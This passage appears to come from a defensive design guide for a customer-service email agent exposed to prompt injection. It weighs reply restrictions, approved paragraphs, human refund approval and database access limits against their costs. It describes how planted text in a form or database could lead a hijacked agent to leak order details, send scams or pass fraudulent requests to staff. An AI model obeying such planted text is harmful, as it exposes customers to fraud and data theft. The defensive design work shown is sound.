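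The agent now has two ways to reply. For a general question, it can send approved paragraphs to the address on the form. For a question about an order, it can write only to the address in the customer's file, and the mail software fills in that address. Once the agent has looked up an order, the software turns off general replies for that enquiry, so planted text can't make the agent send the order details to the address on the form.

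The approved paragraphs stop attackers from using the agent to send scams in the company's name. Without them, an attacker could type another person's address into a public form and get the agent to send that person a scam. The data-flow rules would not prevent this, because the message would contain no private data. With approved paragraphs, however, unusual questions get stiff answers or have to go to an employee.

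An employee approves each refund or change on a screen that shows the original message, including any hidden text, and the old and new details. The payment system sends refunds only to the card used for the original payment, even if the employee approves a different destination.

If each approval takes two minutes, the 20 requests take 40 minutes a day. Approving all 200 replies would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, and the employee would probably stop reading them carefully. If 10 of the 60 customers who ask about orders no longer use the address on file, those 10 have to log in and update it before they get an answer.

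A hijacked agent could still send a customer an unwanted email about their own order, or put a fraudulent request in front of a tired employee. It could no longer send out the customer list, because its account can't retrieve that list. For the same reason, the sales team can no longer ask this agent which customers bought a particular desk. The company could build a second agent for those questions, open only to staff, with no access to the form or to outside email. Even this agent might come across planted text, because outsiders typed the customer names and delivery notes in the database.
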